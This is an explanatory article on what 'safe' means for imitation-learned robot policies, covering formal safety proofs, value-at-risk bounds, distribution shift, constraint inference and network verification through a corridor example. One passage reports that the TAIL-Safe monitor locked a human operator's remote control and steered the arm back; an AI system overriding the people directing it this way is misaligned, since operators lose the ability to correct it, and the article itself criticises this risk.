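# Safety notions for imitation learning: formal safety, risk-sensitive safety and robustness to distribution shift

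## What do people mean by a safe imitation policy?

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a system learns a task from recordings of an expert, usually a human, doing it. Somebody drives a car, flies a drone or guides a robot arm while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's actions, and an algorithm turns the recording into a rule for acting. Engineers use it when a task is easier to show than to program. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. Vision-language-action (VLA) models, the large networks that turn camera images and an instruction into robot actions, learn mostly by imitation. Developers of language models use the same idea when they fine-tune a model on example answers.

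People who deploy imitation learning systems want to call them safe, but they disagree about what that means. *To Do or Not to Do* (Ahmed, Akash and Begum, 2026) states that imitation learning has no universal definition of safety. Such a definition is hard to write because harm depends on the setting. In the paper's example, spilled liquid is a serious hazard in an older adult's home but may matter much less in a factory. Even when people agree on what counts as harm, "safe" can mean at least three things: that the system never breaks a stated constraint, that its risk of bad outcomes stays within a bound, or that it keeps working in situations unlike the ones the expert demonstrated. These claims rest on different assumptions and need different evidence, and a system can satisfy one while failing the others.

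### Copying an expert

A *policy* is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of states (the robot's position, speed and surroundings) and the expert's action in each. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways to learn a policy from demonstrations.

*Behaviour cloning* treats imitation as supervised learning. The engineer collects pairs (x, u) of a state and the expert's action in it, then trains a model, such as a neural network, to predict the action from the state. A common method is to minimise the average of −log π(u | x) over the recorded pairs, so that the policy π gives high probability to the expert's actions. During training, the learner has no further contact with the expert or the environment.

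*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer the expert's aim instead. It infers a reward function (a score for each state and action) that the demonstrator seems to pursue, then looks for the policy that collects the most reward over time. Gammelli and colleagues compare the two methods for a robot that has to cross a city quickly after watching an expert do it. A cloned policy learns to turn right at a particular intersection, and it can fail at one the expert never visited. Inverse reinforcement learning might infer that the expert prefers roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, which is useful on streets that appear in no recording. However, many reward functions explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any demonstration. Each algorithm therefore needs an extra principle for choosing among them.

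Behavioural cloning and inverse reinforcement learning can fail in different ways. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) says that a cloned policy is valid as long as the learned mapping from states to actions is valid, while a policy from inverse reinforcement learning is valid as long as the estimated reward represents the desired behaviour. A cloned robot may therefore choose the wrong action in an unfamiliar state, and a robot that has learned the wrong reward may competently pursue the wrong goal.

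With both kinds of policy, each action affects the situation in which the next decision is made. An image classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't change the next photograph, but a policy that steers slightly wrong puts the robot in a different place, and the next decision starts from there. Engineers call this feedback system the *closed loop*. Because of the feedback, accuracy on the recordings is weak evidence about behaviour. Gao and colleagues cite robomimic, a benchmark study of six learning algorithms on five simulated and three real manipulation tasks, in which a low error on held-out demonstrations did not guarantee that the robot completed the task. A safety claim therefore has to be about whole runs of the closed loop, over some number of steps T, called the *horizon*.

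### A robot in a corridor

A toy example keeps the arithmetic small. A robot drives along a corridor with walls 0.5 m to either side of the centre line. Only its sideways position matters, so let y be its offset from the centre in metres. At each step the robot applies a sideways correction u, the world adds a small push w (a draught, a bump, a slipping wheel), and the new offset is

y' = y + u + w.

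On the floor where the expert gave the demonstrations, the push never exceeds 0.1 m in either direction, so |w| ≤ 0.1. The expert steers by u = −0.5y, which removes half the offset at every step. If the robot is 0.2 m left of centre, the expert steers it 0.1 m to the right. A push of 0.04 m to the left then leaves it 0.14 m left of centre.

The learned policy copies this rule, but its action differs from the expert's by an error e, with |e| ≤ ε. The closed loop becomes y' = 0.5y + e + w. If ε is small enough, one can prove that the robot never touches a wall.

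The "at most ε" bound is doubtful near the wall. An expert who starts in the middle and halves the offset at each step always stays within 0.2 m of the centre, because pushes of 0.1 m can only add up to 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 and so on. The recordings then contain no data from the remaining 0.3 m on each side. An engineer can measure how well the policy copies the expert near the centre line, but near the wall ε is a guess about how the policy extrapolates, unless somebody deliberately collects demonstrations there.

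### Niekum's list

In his 2019 workshop talk *Scaling Probabilistically Safe Learning to Robotics*, the roboticist Scott Niekum listed five things it can mean for a learning agent to be "safe". A self-driving car has *formal safety* if it provably never crashes as long as some model holds. A stock-market agent has *risk-sensitive safety* if it has bounded value at risk, a financial measure of how large the bad losses get. An image classifier has *robust safety* if it resists poisoned training data or adversarial examples, which are inputs an attacker has altered to fool it. An advertising policy has *monotonic safety* if, with high probability, it improves at every update, and a walking robot is capable of *safe exploration* if it can try new gaits without falling over. Niekum wrote in the abstract that researchers had done very little work on safe imitation learning, which is harder than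 safe reinforcement learning because the learner isn't given the demonstrator's reward function.

Monotonic safety and safe exploration are about agents that go on learning from their own trials. A cloned policy has stopped learning by the time it starts work, so for the most part neither applies to it. (The exception is a training scheme that puts a half-trained policy on the real robot and asks an expert to correct it. Then the robot may well hit something during training, and safe exploration is back on the table.)

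Niekum's example of robust safety involves an adversary who tampers with the data or the input. Imitation policies more often meet trouble that nobody intended, such as a new building or a heavier load. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which Niekum recommends as a more complete taxonomy, discusses that kind of trouble as "robustness to distributional shift". Its example is a cleaning robot whose strategies for an office might be dangerous on a factory floor. From here on, *robustness* means that the policy keeps working in situations unlike those demonstrated.

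Such situations can arise in two ways. In *policy-induced shift*, the policy acts a little differently from the expert and so may reach states the expert never visited. In *environment shift*, the world differs from the one in the recordings. Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025) object in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* that much of the field considers only the first. They point out that imperfect models and outside disturbances cause a shift even if the learner copies the expert perfectly.

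Some researchers treat robustness as separate from safety. Gao and colleagues define robustness as maintaining task performance under disturbances and changes, and safety as keeping risks within stated limits during learning and operation. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (Aboudonia and Hovakimyan, 2026) also treats them as two requirements, asking a drone both to cope with an uncertain environment and to stay out of unsafe regions. The distinction has some merit. A corridor robot that stops whenever the floor looks wet has poor robustness, but most building managers would call it safe. The two overlap when failing at the task is itself the harm, as it is for a robot whose task is to avoid the walls.

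### Correctness plus confidence

Niekum also proposed a general definition, intended to cover everything on the list, that safety is correctness plus confidence. Correctness means meeting or exceeding some measure of performance. Confidence means having a guarantee, possibly a probabilistic one, that the system is correct. By this definition, a policy that happens never to crash is not safe if nobody has grounds for relying on it. A policy proven to crash in half its runs is not safe either, because its performance is well established but inadequate.

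A later paper with Niekum among its authors writes the idea as a formula. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, require a training algorithm to satisfy

Pr( g(alg(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here D is the training data, alg(D) is the model that the algorithm produces from it, and g measures how far the model exceeds the tolerated harm, so a model with g ≤ 0 counts as safe. The algorithm splits the data in two, trains a candidate model on one part, and uses the other part to compute an upper bound on g that should hold with probability 1 − δ. If the bound is above zero, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

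The probability in that formula refers to repetitions of the entire procedure with fresh data, not to a single model's outputs. With δ = 0.05, at most 5% of those repetitions would return an unsafe model. How much harm a "safe" model may do depends on g, which in this paper on language models is the *average* harmfulness of responses. A model with a very low average could pass even if one answer in ten thousand were appalling. This is less a flaw in the definition than a result of leaving "correctness" for its users to specify.

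Ahmed and colleagues use a quite different definition, which they call an "execution guarantee". It holds for a region of states if the policy, when it starts there, reaches its own maximum attainable success rate. They use the best rate seen in trials as the reference, and on the real robot one of their test policies succeeded in only 65 to 70% of uncluttered runs before they added a recovery controller. As worded, the definition could be met by a policy that fails three times in ten. Their formal statement is stricter and requires that, while the state remains in the region, the policy eventually reaches the goal. Neither version mentions harm, so a robot could knock over a glass on the way to the cup and still satisfy the formal one.

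*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016) instead defines safety as minimising both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of unwanted outcomes severe enough to count as harmful. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, unlike the chance in a lottery with known odds. The paper calls it key because harm often occurs in rare or unexpected conditions. For example, data from a dry floor can support high confidence about dry floors but none about wet ones, and the "correctness plus confidence" definition takes wet floors into account only if someone included them in the measure of performance.

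### What each claim ranges over

The three notions become easier to compare once one asks which cases each claim has to cover.

| Claim | Has to hold over | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Formal safety | All permitted starts and all permitted disturbances | From any start in a stated zone, and under any sequence of pushes of up to 0.1 m, the robot never hits a wall |
| Risk-sensitive safety | A probability distribution over outcomes | With starts and pushes that follow a stated distribution, the value at risk of a run's loss stays under a limit |
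| Robustness | A set of possible environments | On every floor in a stated list, the collision rate stays close to its dry-floor level |

A policy is formally safe only if no sequence of disturbances within a given bound can lead to an unsafe state, however unlikely that sequence is. Formal safety therefore requires a model of the system and a bound on the disturbances, but no probabilities. It does not cover disturbances beyond that bound.

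Risk-sensitive safety tolerates some bad runs but limits how bad the worst ones may be. *Value at risk* (VaR) at level α is the smallest value such that the loss is at or below it with probability at least α. If an investment has a 95% VaR of $500, the investor loses $500 or less at least 95% of the time. VaR does not measure how large the losses are in the remaining cases. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) includes them by averaging the loss over the worst 1 − α share of outcomes.

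The distribution can also be over reward functions instead of runs. In *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration*, Brown and Niekum (2017) imagine a hospital robot that lifts patients out of bed and has to judge its own policy from an expert's demonstrations. The robot doesn't know the expert's reward function, so the distribution covers the reward functions that fit the demonstrations. The loss is the gap in expected performance between the robot's policy and the best one for a given reward function. They chose VaR because a worst-case bound depends on extreme reward functions that hardly match the demonstrations. Their claim includes two percentages that readers tend to confuse. The first, α, sets how far into the tail the bound reaches, and the second, 1 − δ, is the confidence that the estimate of that bound is right.

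Control engineers have their own scale of safety, which includes some of these notions. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff et al., 2021) distinguishes three strengths of a constraint c ≤ 0 (in the corridor, c = |y| − 0.5). The strongest requires the constraint to hold at every step. The second requires it to hold at each step with probability at least p. The weakest only discourages violations, for instance by adding a penalty to the cost that the controller minimises. The second is weaker than it looks, because p applies to each step separately. With p = 0.999 and 100 independent steps, nearly 10% of runs could break the constraint at least once.

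The term "robust" can also mislead. In control theory, "robust control" guarantees stability for every disturbance within a bound set in advance, and the disturbance may include unknown dynamics. In the table above, that belongs with formal safety, not robustness to distribution shift. Some shifts can be moved into the formal category. For example, an engineer who can describe the wet floor as a larger bound on w can try to include it in the proof, though the proof may no longer hold.

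### Three policies that come apart

Suppose each run in the corridor has a loss of 1 if the robot hits a wall and 0 otherwise, and the building's owner requires a 95% VaR of zero. The following three policies are imaginary.

The first policy copies the expert exactly, so ε = 0, and its designers have proved that the robot never hits a wall while |w| ≤ 0.1. Then someone mops the floor, and the robot slides 0.3 m to the left at every step. Starting from the centre, it is at 0.3 m after one step, at 0.15 + 0.3 = 0.45 m after two, and at 0.525 m after three, which is past the wall. The proof is valid, but its assumption that |w| ≤ 0.1 is false on this floor. Better imitation would not have helped, because the expert would hit the wall too.

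The second policy never leaves the dry floor. It usually copies the expert closely, but its error can reach 0.2 m. If that error coincides with a 0.1 m push in the same direction for three consecutive steps, the total is again 0.3 m per step, and the robot hits the wall by the same route. Suppose this happens in one run in 1,000. Since the other 99.9% of runs have zero loss, the 95% VaR is zero and the policy meets the owner's requirement. It is not formally safe, because a permitted sequence of disturbances leads to a collision. How much this matters depends on how often the robot runs. At 200 trips a day, it would hit the wall about every five days, and the VaR would still be zero even if each collision put someone in hospital.

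The third policy is a poor copy of the expert. It steers twice as hard, with u = −y, and so cancels its whole offset at each step. This keeps it within 0.3 m of the centre when it slides on the mopped floor. But its camera loses the centre line in 8% of runs on each floor, whether dry, wet or carpeted, and it then drives into the wall. If robustness means that performance doesn't get worse when the environment changes, this policy is fully robust. It still fails the owner's requirement on every floor, because only 92% of runs end without loss and the 95% VaR is therefore 1.

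A fair objection is that nobody wants this kind of robustness, and that the claim should have set a maximum collision rate for every floor. That claim would be better, and it would nest one notion inside another by requiring the 95% VaR to be zero on each listed floor. If the third robot had a camera that failed in 4% of runs instead of 8%, it would meet this requirement on every floor but still hit the wall once in every 25 trips.

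## Who defines harm when the data are only demonstrations?

The building's owner judged all three corridor policies by whether they hit a wall, a test nobody could have inferred from the demonstrations alone. The expert in the recordings stays within 0.2 m of the centre line. That fits a rule against touching the walls, a rule against coming within 0.2 m of them, or no rule and a preference for the middle of the floor. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls the recovery of an expert's constraints "ill-posed" for this reason, and illustrates the problem with an expert's path and three different forbidden regions that explain it equally well.

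A safety proof requires a constraint and value at risk requires a loss, so both depend on a definition of harm. A person can write that definition, or an algorithm can try to infer it from what the expert avoided. Designers can also leave harm undefined and call the robot safe as long as it stays where its policy is known to succeed.

### Writing the constraint by hand

Writing the constraint is easy for a robot with one job in one place. The corridor's 0.5 m limit, for example, requires only a tape measure. More tasks mean more constraints to write, and Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) argue in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* that users can't realistically program every constraint a robot should obey across all its tasks. Some constraints are also hard to put into numbers. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) give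 the example of an off-road vehicle that must avoid any terrain that would flip it over.

Other constraints change with the setting. A manufacturer that sells the same robot to older adults and to factories can't use one rule about spilled liquid for both. Liu and colleagues describe a similar problem on motorways, where a short gap between merging cars is acceptable in slow, dense traffic and good weather, but not at high speed in bad weather. A partial remedy is to make the constraint an input, though someone still has to specify it. *AnySafe* (2025) describes a safety filter that takes the forbidden region at run time, and in tests it kept the robot safe about as often as a filter trained for one fixed region.

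A written constraint also describes only the harm itself, and the mistake that leads a robot to break it may happen much earlier. Cao, Joa and Borrelli (2025), in *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing*, start from a constraint and a target that a person has specified, and call a state safe if some sequence of actions leads from it to the target without violating the constraint. Their method needs failed runs as well as successful ones to learn which states are safe. It counts every state on a successful run as safe, and a state on a failed run as unsafe unless nearby safe states surround it. Crashes do no damage in simulation, but few owners of a real racing car would be willing to crash it to collect this data.

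### Inferring it from what the expert gave up

*Inverse constraint learning* infers constraints from the better options an expert passed up. Chou and colleagues reason that if an expert takes the best safe path, any path that scores better on the task objective must be unsafe. Their algorithm samples better-scoring paths that the robot could physically follow, divides the space into cells, and searches for a way to label the cells so that every demonstrated path stays in safe cells and every sampled path enters at least one unsafe cell.

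Suppose the shortest way across a room runs over tiles A, B, C and D. The expert steps on A, walks around B and C, and rejoins the path at D. A and D are therefore safe, and at least one of B and C must be unsafe, but this demonstration doesn't show which. If the expert crosses C in another demonstration, C is safe and B must be unsafe.

This works only if the expert is efficient and the learner knows what the expert was trying to achieve. Chou and colleagues allow for a somewhat inefficient expert, at the price of weaker evidence: if the expert's path may be up to 10% longer than the best one, an 11 m detour rules out only alternatives shorter than 10 m. An unknown aim does more damage, because then the expert may have walked round tile B to enjoy the view. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, try to separate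 such preferences from real constraints by using several experts who have different objectives but share the same constraints. Most methods simply assume that the reward is known. (Uncertainty about the reward is the problem that Brown and Niekum's value-at-risk bounds address.)

Even when the reward is known, a detour doesn't reveal whether the expert considers a place forbidden or merely undesirable. Liu and colleagues give an example in which the direct route earns 10, the detour earns 9, and the expert always takes the detour. Either a ban on the direct route or a penalty of 1.5 would explain this choice. In a different building where the detour earns only 8, a robot that learned the ban would still take it, but a robot that learned the penalty would calculate 8.5 for the direct route and take that instead. The original demonstrations can't show which robot is right, which matters a great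 deal if the place is a stairwell.

Some hazards leave no evidence in the demonstrations. A stairwell off everyone's shortest route never causes a detour. Detours also reveal little about the middle of a large hazard, since any path to the middle has to cross the edge, and the edge alone explains why the expert stayed out. Many algorithms fill such gaps by choosing the smallest set of constraints that accounts for the data. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) describes the search for that set as intractable, so programs use greedy shortcuts. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019), for instance, adds one constraint at a time, always the one that makes the demonstrations most likely, and tests this method on recordings of people walking round an obstacle. The smallest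 set is a reasonable choice for explaining behaviour, but it seems the wrong default for safety because it treats a place as allowed whenever there's no evidence against it.

Recent methods are better at finding the hazards that do cause detours. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use only safe demonstrations. They fit a model of the robot's motion to the demonstrations, add random noise to short stretches of the expert's actions, and simulate the results. They treat an altered stretch as unsafe if it would have earned a higher reward than the expert's, since an optimal expert would otherwise have chosen it.

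In four simulated mazes, the area shared by the learned and true unsafe regions averaged 0.71 of the area covered by either, against 0.43 for an earlier method that also had data from possibly unsafe runs. A robot planning with the new maps spent 4 to 9% of its time steps inside forbidden regions, compared with 14 to 21% for the earlier method. Some of these violations occurred because the controller cuts corners in the mazes, and even with the true map it was in violation for up to 6% of steps. This is real progress, but the learned constraint is still a long way from one that could support a proof.

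### Where failure becomes unavoidable

Qadri and colleagues argue that even when inverse constraint learning works perfectly, it recovers something other than the harm the expert had in mind.

Their example is a driver who crosses a forest without hitting a tree. The *failure set* contains the states in which the car has hit a tree. The *backward reachable tube* contains the failure set and every state from which a crash is unavoidable. (Cao and colleagues use the same term for nearly the opposite, the states that can still reach the target safely.) If a car that can't steer is travelling towards a tree at 10 m/s, and its brakes slow it by 5 m/s every second, it needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m to stop. At that speed, every position closer than 10 m to the tree is in the tube.

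Entering the tube means crashing later, and staying out of it is enough to avoid a crash. Qadri and colleagues prove that the rules "avoid the tree" and "avoid the tube" have exactly the same best policies. No number of safe demonstrations is therefore enough to determine which of the two rules a driver is following.

They then prove which one a learner ends up with. An idealised algorithm trains a policy with no constraints, compares how often that policy and the expert visit each state, and scores the state by

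c(s) = log( ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s) ),

where ρ is the frequency of visits. The score is infinite wherever the learner goes and the expert never does. If the unconstrained learner sometimes visits every state, and the expert sometimes visits every state outside the tube, the states with infinite score are exactly the tube.

Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that the condition on the expert is hard to guarantee in practice, although demonstrations of many tasks help. Without it, the learned region extends beyond the tube to include safe states that the expert avoids only out of habit. In the corridor, the expert never goes beyond 0.2 m, so this method would mark everything from there to the wall as unsafe, even though a robot at 0.4 m can easily steer back. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025), which builds on the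 result, also warns that the learned constraint can include safe states the expert doesn't visit.

To check the theory, Qadri and colleagues simulated two cars driving round a circular obstacle, one agile and one with less than half the control over its speed and turning. They learned a constraint for each car from about 200 demonstrations and computed the true tubes with a numerical solver. The learned regions resembled the tubes, and the less agile car's region was larger. The agile car's tube nearly matched the obstacle, which may explain why earlier researchers, who often used agile simulated robots, thought they were recovering the obstacle.

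For a robot that works with the same body and load as in the demonstrations, the tube is arguably more useful to know, because the robot can use it to react while there is still time. But a constraint learned on one machine can be wrong for another. If the car's brakes were twice as strong, it could stop in 5 m, and the constraint learned from the old car would be needlessly restrictive. Conversely, a constraint learned from the strong-braked car permits a speed of 10 m/s at 7 m from the tree, where the weak-braked car can no longer avoid a crash. A planner that looks ahead with the weak-braked car's own dynamics would still avoid that state, but a monitor that checks only whether the present state is forbidden would allow it.

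Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations on machines with different dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and keeping only the states that all of them forbid. That overlap should shrink towards the tree, but it can't get smaller than the tube of the most agile machine in the collection. They leave the experiment to future work.

### Staying where the policy succeeds

The *execution guarantee* of Ahmed and colleagues requires only that the policy reach its own best success rate from a given region, so they don't have to determine what the expert was avoiding. To find that region, they look for robot poses from which the goal is visible and the policy can recognise what it sees.

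The method shifts and rotates the poses in the demonstrations to generate nearby candidates. Each candidate x gets a visibility score FOV(x), which is highest when the target is at the centre of the camera image and falls to zero when it leaves the frame. Each candidate also gets a recognisability score. To compute it, the method builds a three-dimensional model of the scene from photographs, renders the view from x, and passes it through the policy's image encoder. The score is RECOG(x) = exp(−D²/2), where D is the statistical distance between this view and the views in the demonstrations. The product h(x) = FOV(x) · RECOG(x) is meant to be positive inside the safe region and negative outside.

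The robot must also be able to stay in the region. Ahmed and colleagues use Mitio Nagumo's 1942 theorem, under which a system stays inside a set if its velocity at every point on the boundary points inwards or along the edge. A recovery controller changes the policy's action as little as possible to meet that condition. This makes the region a *control-invariant set*, where some available action always keeps the robot inside. This relies on the assumptions that the robot can move in any direction from any pose, and that nothing hides the goal unless it also did so in the demonstrations.

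The published formulas contain two errors. Both scores lie between 0 and 1, so their product is never negative and the test h ≥ 0 accepts every pose. The test needs a positive cut-off. The inequality in the recovery controller also has the wrong sign, because at the boundary it would permit only motion outwards or along the edge.

Ahmed and colleagues tested Diffusion Policy and Crossway Diffusion Policy, which both generate actions by gradually removing noise from a random signal. The policies had to lift an object in simulation and put a piece of candy in a bin with a real Franka arm. The real-arm tests used 20, 30 or 50 runs per condition, and the ranges below cover these different numbers of runs.

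| Setting | Diffusion Policy: alone → with recovery | Crossway: alone → with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, clean | 40–70% → 98–99% | 91–93% → 100% |
| Simulation, cluttered | 75–80% → 92–93% | 48–52% → 78–80% |
| Real arm, clean | 65–70% → 84–85% | 55–62% → 85–87% |
| Real arm, cluttered | 65–70% → 86% | 50–60% → 82–84% |

Recovery helped in every row of the table. It also helped when the researchers both pushed the arm off course and added unfamiliar objects in the same run. In those runs on the real arm in the clean setup, Crossway succeeded 42% of the time without recovery and 84% with it.

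Their follow-up, *TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026), adds a score for graspability, which measures how close the gripper is to a pose from which it could hold the object. Because the gripper inevitably blocks the camera's view during a grasp, a small network changes the weights of the three scores as the task proceeds. With equal weights, the monitor recognised none of 152 safe runs. *TAIL-Safe* also subtracts a learned threshold from the combined score h, so h can be negative.

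A good score now doesn't rule out trouble in three seconds' time, so Ahmed and Begum train a second network, Q(s, a), to predict the lowest score that the rest of the run will reach. Its training target at each step is

y_t = min( h_t, γ·y_{t+1} ),

with γ = 0.99 and a final value of +1 for success or −1 for failure. The training data must include failures, which they produce in a digital copy of the scene: about 500 runs per task, 40% of them failed. On the real robot, whenever Q falls below zero, the program nudges the proposed action in the direction that raises Q fastest.

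The test policy succeeded in only 20 to 25% of runs when the researchers moved and rotated the objects. With TAIL-Safe, it succeeded in every run on two tasks, each tested in 200 simulated and 50 real runs. The results are striking but cover a narrow range, since the objects moved by at most 5 cm and turned by at most 30°. Ahmed and Begum call the assurance empirical rather than formal, and they report that the digital copy had predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality. It is unclear how much warning the monitor gives, because the paper reports 410 ms in one place and 23 ms, less than half of one control step, in another.

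### Is success enough?

On the real arm, roughly one run in seven failed under the original execution guarantee. The informal definition allows this, although its reference rate is hard to pin down because it comes from runs without recovery, and the recovery controller then beats it. The stricter formal statement does not allow these failures, because if the controller kept the arm inside the region, as Ahmed and colleagues report, every run should have reached the goal. The argument is weak where it moves from seeing and recognising the goal to reaching it, a step the invariance theorem doesn't cover. A robot can see a piece of candy perfectly and still fumble it, and Ahmed and colleagues list the lack of a grasping model among their limitations.

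A higher success rate would fix that problem, but not the problem of harm done during a successful task. Ahmed and Begum say that their assurance would stop a robot from breaking a glass through a bad grasp, a case in which the harm is also a task failure. But a robot could deliver an open jar of milk to the table and spill half of it on the way, even if the jar stayed visible, recognisable and firmly held. They describe the aim as executing the task "the way it was learned from demonstrations", which might exclude the spill if the expert never spilled, but their experiments measure only whether the task succeeded.

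TAIL-Safe can also override a human operator. In one trial, a person steering the arm by remote control pushed it out of the safe region, and TAIL-Safe locked the control device and steered the arm back. This is helpful if the person's hand slipped, but it could be harmful if the person was moving the arm away from a child, because the monitor would have had no score for the child.

Ahmed and colleagues have a serious reply to these objections, which is that the alternatives are rarely available where people want to use these robots. End users teach them a wide range of tasks, so nobody knows the constraints in advance. Constraints that depend on context are hard to extract from demonstrations, and most control-theoretic methods need a model of the robot's dynamics, which is hard to learn from a few noisy recordings. Other researchers avoid these problems with hand-written constraints or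 task-specific simulators, which a family teaching a robot to sort medicine won't have. A definition of safety based only on where the policy works can at least be applied as soon as the robot arrives.

That is a good argument for using the definition, but a weaker one for calling the result safety. The definition is also not quite as independent of the task as the name suggests. TAIL-Safe's graspability score suits grasping tasks, and Ahmed and Begum say that pushing or pouring would need a different criterion. The earlier system also filters its candidate poses with a few geometric rules, one of which keeps the gripper a set distance above the table. That distance comes from the demonstrations, but the rule exists because a person decided that hitting the table counts as harm.

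## How can a learned policy be proved never to break a constraint?

Once somebody has written a constraint down, such as a minimum height for the gripper above the table, an engineer can try to prove that the policy never breaks it. Let x_t be the state at step t, π the policy, w_t the disturbance, and f a model of how the system moves, so that x_{t+1} = f(x_t, π(x_t), w_t). The policy is formally safe if

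x_t ∈ S for every start x_0 ∈ I, every sequence of disturbances w_0, w_1, … ∈ W, and every step t.

Here I is the set of permitted starts, W the set of permitted disturbances, and S the set of states that satisfy the constraint. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses a similar definition that covers only the first T steps and also requires the system to reach a goal. The limit of T steps weakens the safety claim, since a robot proved safe for 50 steps may still crash on the 51st.

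Even the corridor has infinitely many starting points and sequences of pushes, so a proof has to cover them all together rather than check them one by one.

### The corridor proof

The simplest way to prove that a policy never breaks a constraint is to find an *invariant set*, a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside it. If an invariant set contains every permitted start and lies within the safe set S, the policy is always safe. Proving invariance only requires showing that one step from any state in the set stays in the set, because the same argument then applies to every later step.

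In the corridor, the closed loop is y' = 0.5y + e + w, with pushes |w| ≤ 0.1 and copying errors |e| ≤ ε. Suppose the robot is somewhere between the walls, so |y| ≤ 0.5. Then

|y'| ≤ 0.5 · 0.5 + 0.1 + ε = 0.35 + ε,

which is at most 0.5 if ε ≤ 0.15. A policy that never differs from the expert's action by more than 15 cm therefore keeps the robot between the walls, whatever the pushes do. With an error of up to 20 cm the proof fails, and rightly so, because such a policy can hit the wall.

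A smaller interval can also be invariant. A robot that starts within r metres of the centre stays within r metres if 0.5r + 0.1 + ε ≤ r, which rearranges to r ≥ 0.2 + 2ε. With ε = 0.05, the interval can be as small as r = 0.3, and the engineer needs no information about the policy beyond 0.3 m. But the expert's recordings stop at 0.2 m. Unless the copy is perfect, r is larger than 0.2, so the proof still needs an error bound for some states that the expert never visited.

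### Bounding a network between the sample points

The bound on e must hold at every point of the interval, so testing the policy at a selection of points doesn't prove it. If an engineer compares the policy with the expert's rule every 10 cm, they could find perfect agreement even though the network steers 0.3 m too far towards the wall in a 2 cm band around y = 0.45. From 0.45 m, the robot could then move to 0.225 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.625 m, well past the wall. Denser samples help only if the engineer also knows how fast the error can change. If it changes by at most 4 cm per centimetre of travel and the samples are 1 cm apart, the error at any point between them is at most 2 cm larger than at the nearest sample.

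A neural network's weights are known, so a computer can bound its output over a whole region instead. The basic method pushes intervals through the layers. Take a tiny network with two neurons that copies the expert exactly:

u = −0.5 · relu(y) + 0.5 · relu(−y),

where relu(v) is v if v is positive and 0 otherwise. For y between −0.5 and 0.5, each neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.5, so u lies between −0.25 and 0.25. That is correct. But if the computer now adds up the ranges of y, u and w to bound the next position, it gets ±(0.5 + 0.25 + 0.1) = ±0.85 m, which is outside the corridor. The true limit is 0.35 m.

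The policy is safe, but the check failed to verify it. The calculation ignored the connection between y and u, so it included cases such as a robot at the right-hand wall steering right, which this policy never does. Bounds like these are *over-approximations*, meaning they contain everything that can happen and also some things that can't. If the over-approximation stays clear of the walls, the policy is certainly safe, but otherwise the result is inconclusive.

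One remedy is to split the region. For y between 0.25 and 0.5, u lies between −0.25 and −0.125, so the next position is at most 0.5 − 0.125 + 0.1 = 0.475 m. For y between 0 and 0.25, it is at most 0.35 m. The left half is a mirror image, so four pieces are enough to prove the policy safe. Another remedy is to keep each bound as a straight line in y instead of a pair of numbers. On this network, suitable lines give −0.5y − 0.125 ≤ u ≤ −0.5y + 0.125. The next position is then at most 0.5y + 0.225, or 0.475 m at the wall, which proves the policy safe without splitting the region.

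The verifier α,β-CROWN combines both remedies. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how it replaces each nonlinear operation with straight-line bounds, combines these bounds across the network and the model of the plant (the machine under control), and splits any region that remains inconclusive. It can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor, but the number of pieces is its weak point. Verifying networks with ReLU-type neurons is NP-hard, and in the worst case the splitting takes exponentially many checks (*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, 2026).

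### Reachability analysis

An engineer who doesn't know an invariant set can use *reachability analysis*, which means starting from the set I and computing every state the system could be in after one step, two steps and so on. In the corridor, a perfect copy that starts within 0.1 m of the centre is within 0.15 m after one step, within 0.175 m after two, and never beyond 0.2 m.

In more than one dimension, the sets become awkward shapes, so programs enclose them in simpler ones, and the excess accumulates. Suppose the dynamics rotate a square set of states by 45° at every step. An upright box around the rotated square has sides √2 times as long. If the program then rotates that box, encloses it in another, and continues this way, the sides are 32 times their original length after ten steps, although the true set hasn't grown. Engineers call this the *wrapping effect*. *Formal Methods in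 Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the reasons early tools for neural controllers gave such loose results.

Another method works backwards from the failures to compute all the states from which the policy could reach one. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) did this in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* for a simulated rover whose network imitates a planning controller. They solve an equation on a grid of states for V(x, t), the rover's smallest margin to a collision over the rest of the run under worst-case errors. States where V is zero or less are potentially unsafe.

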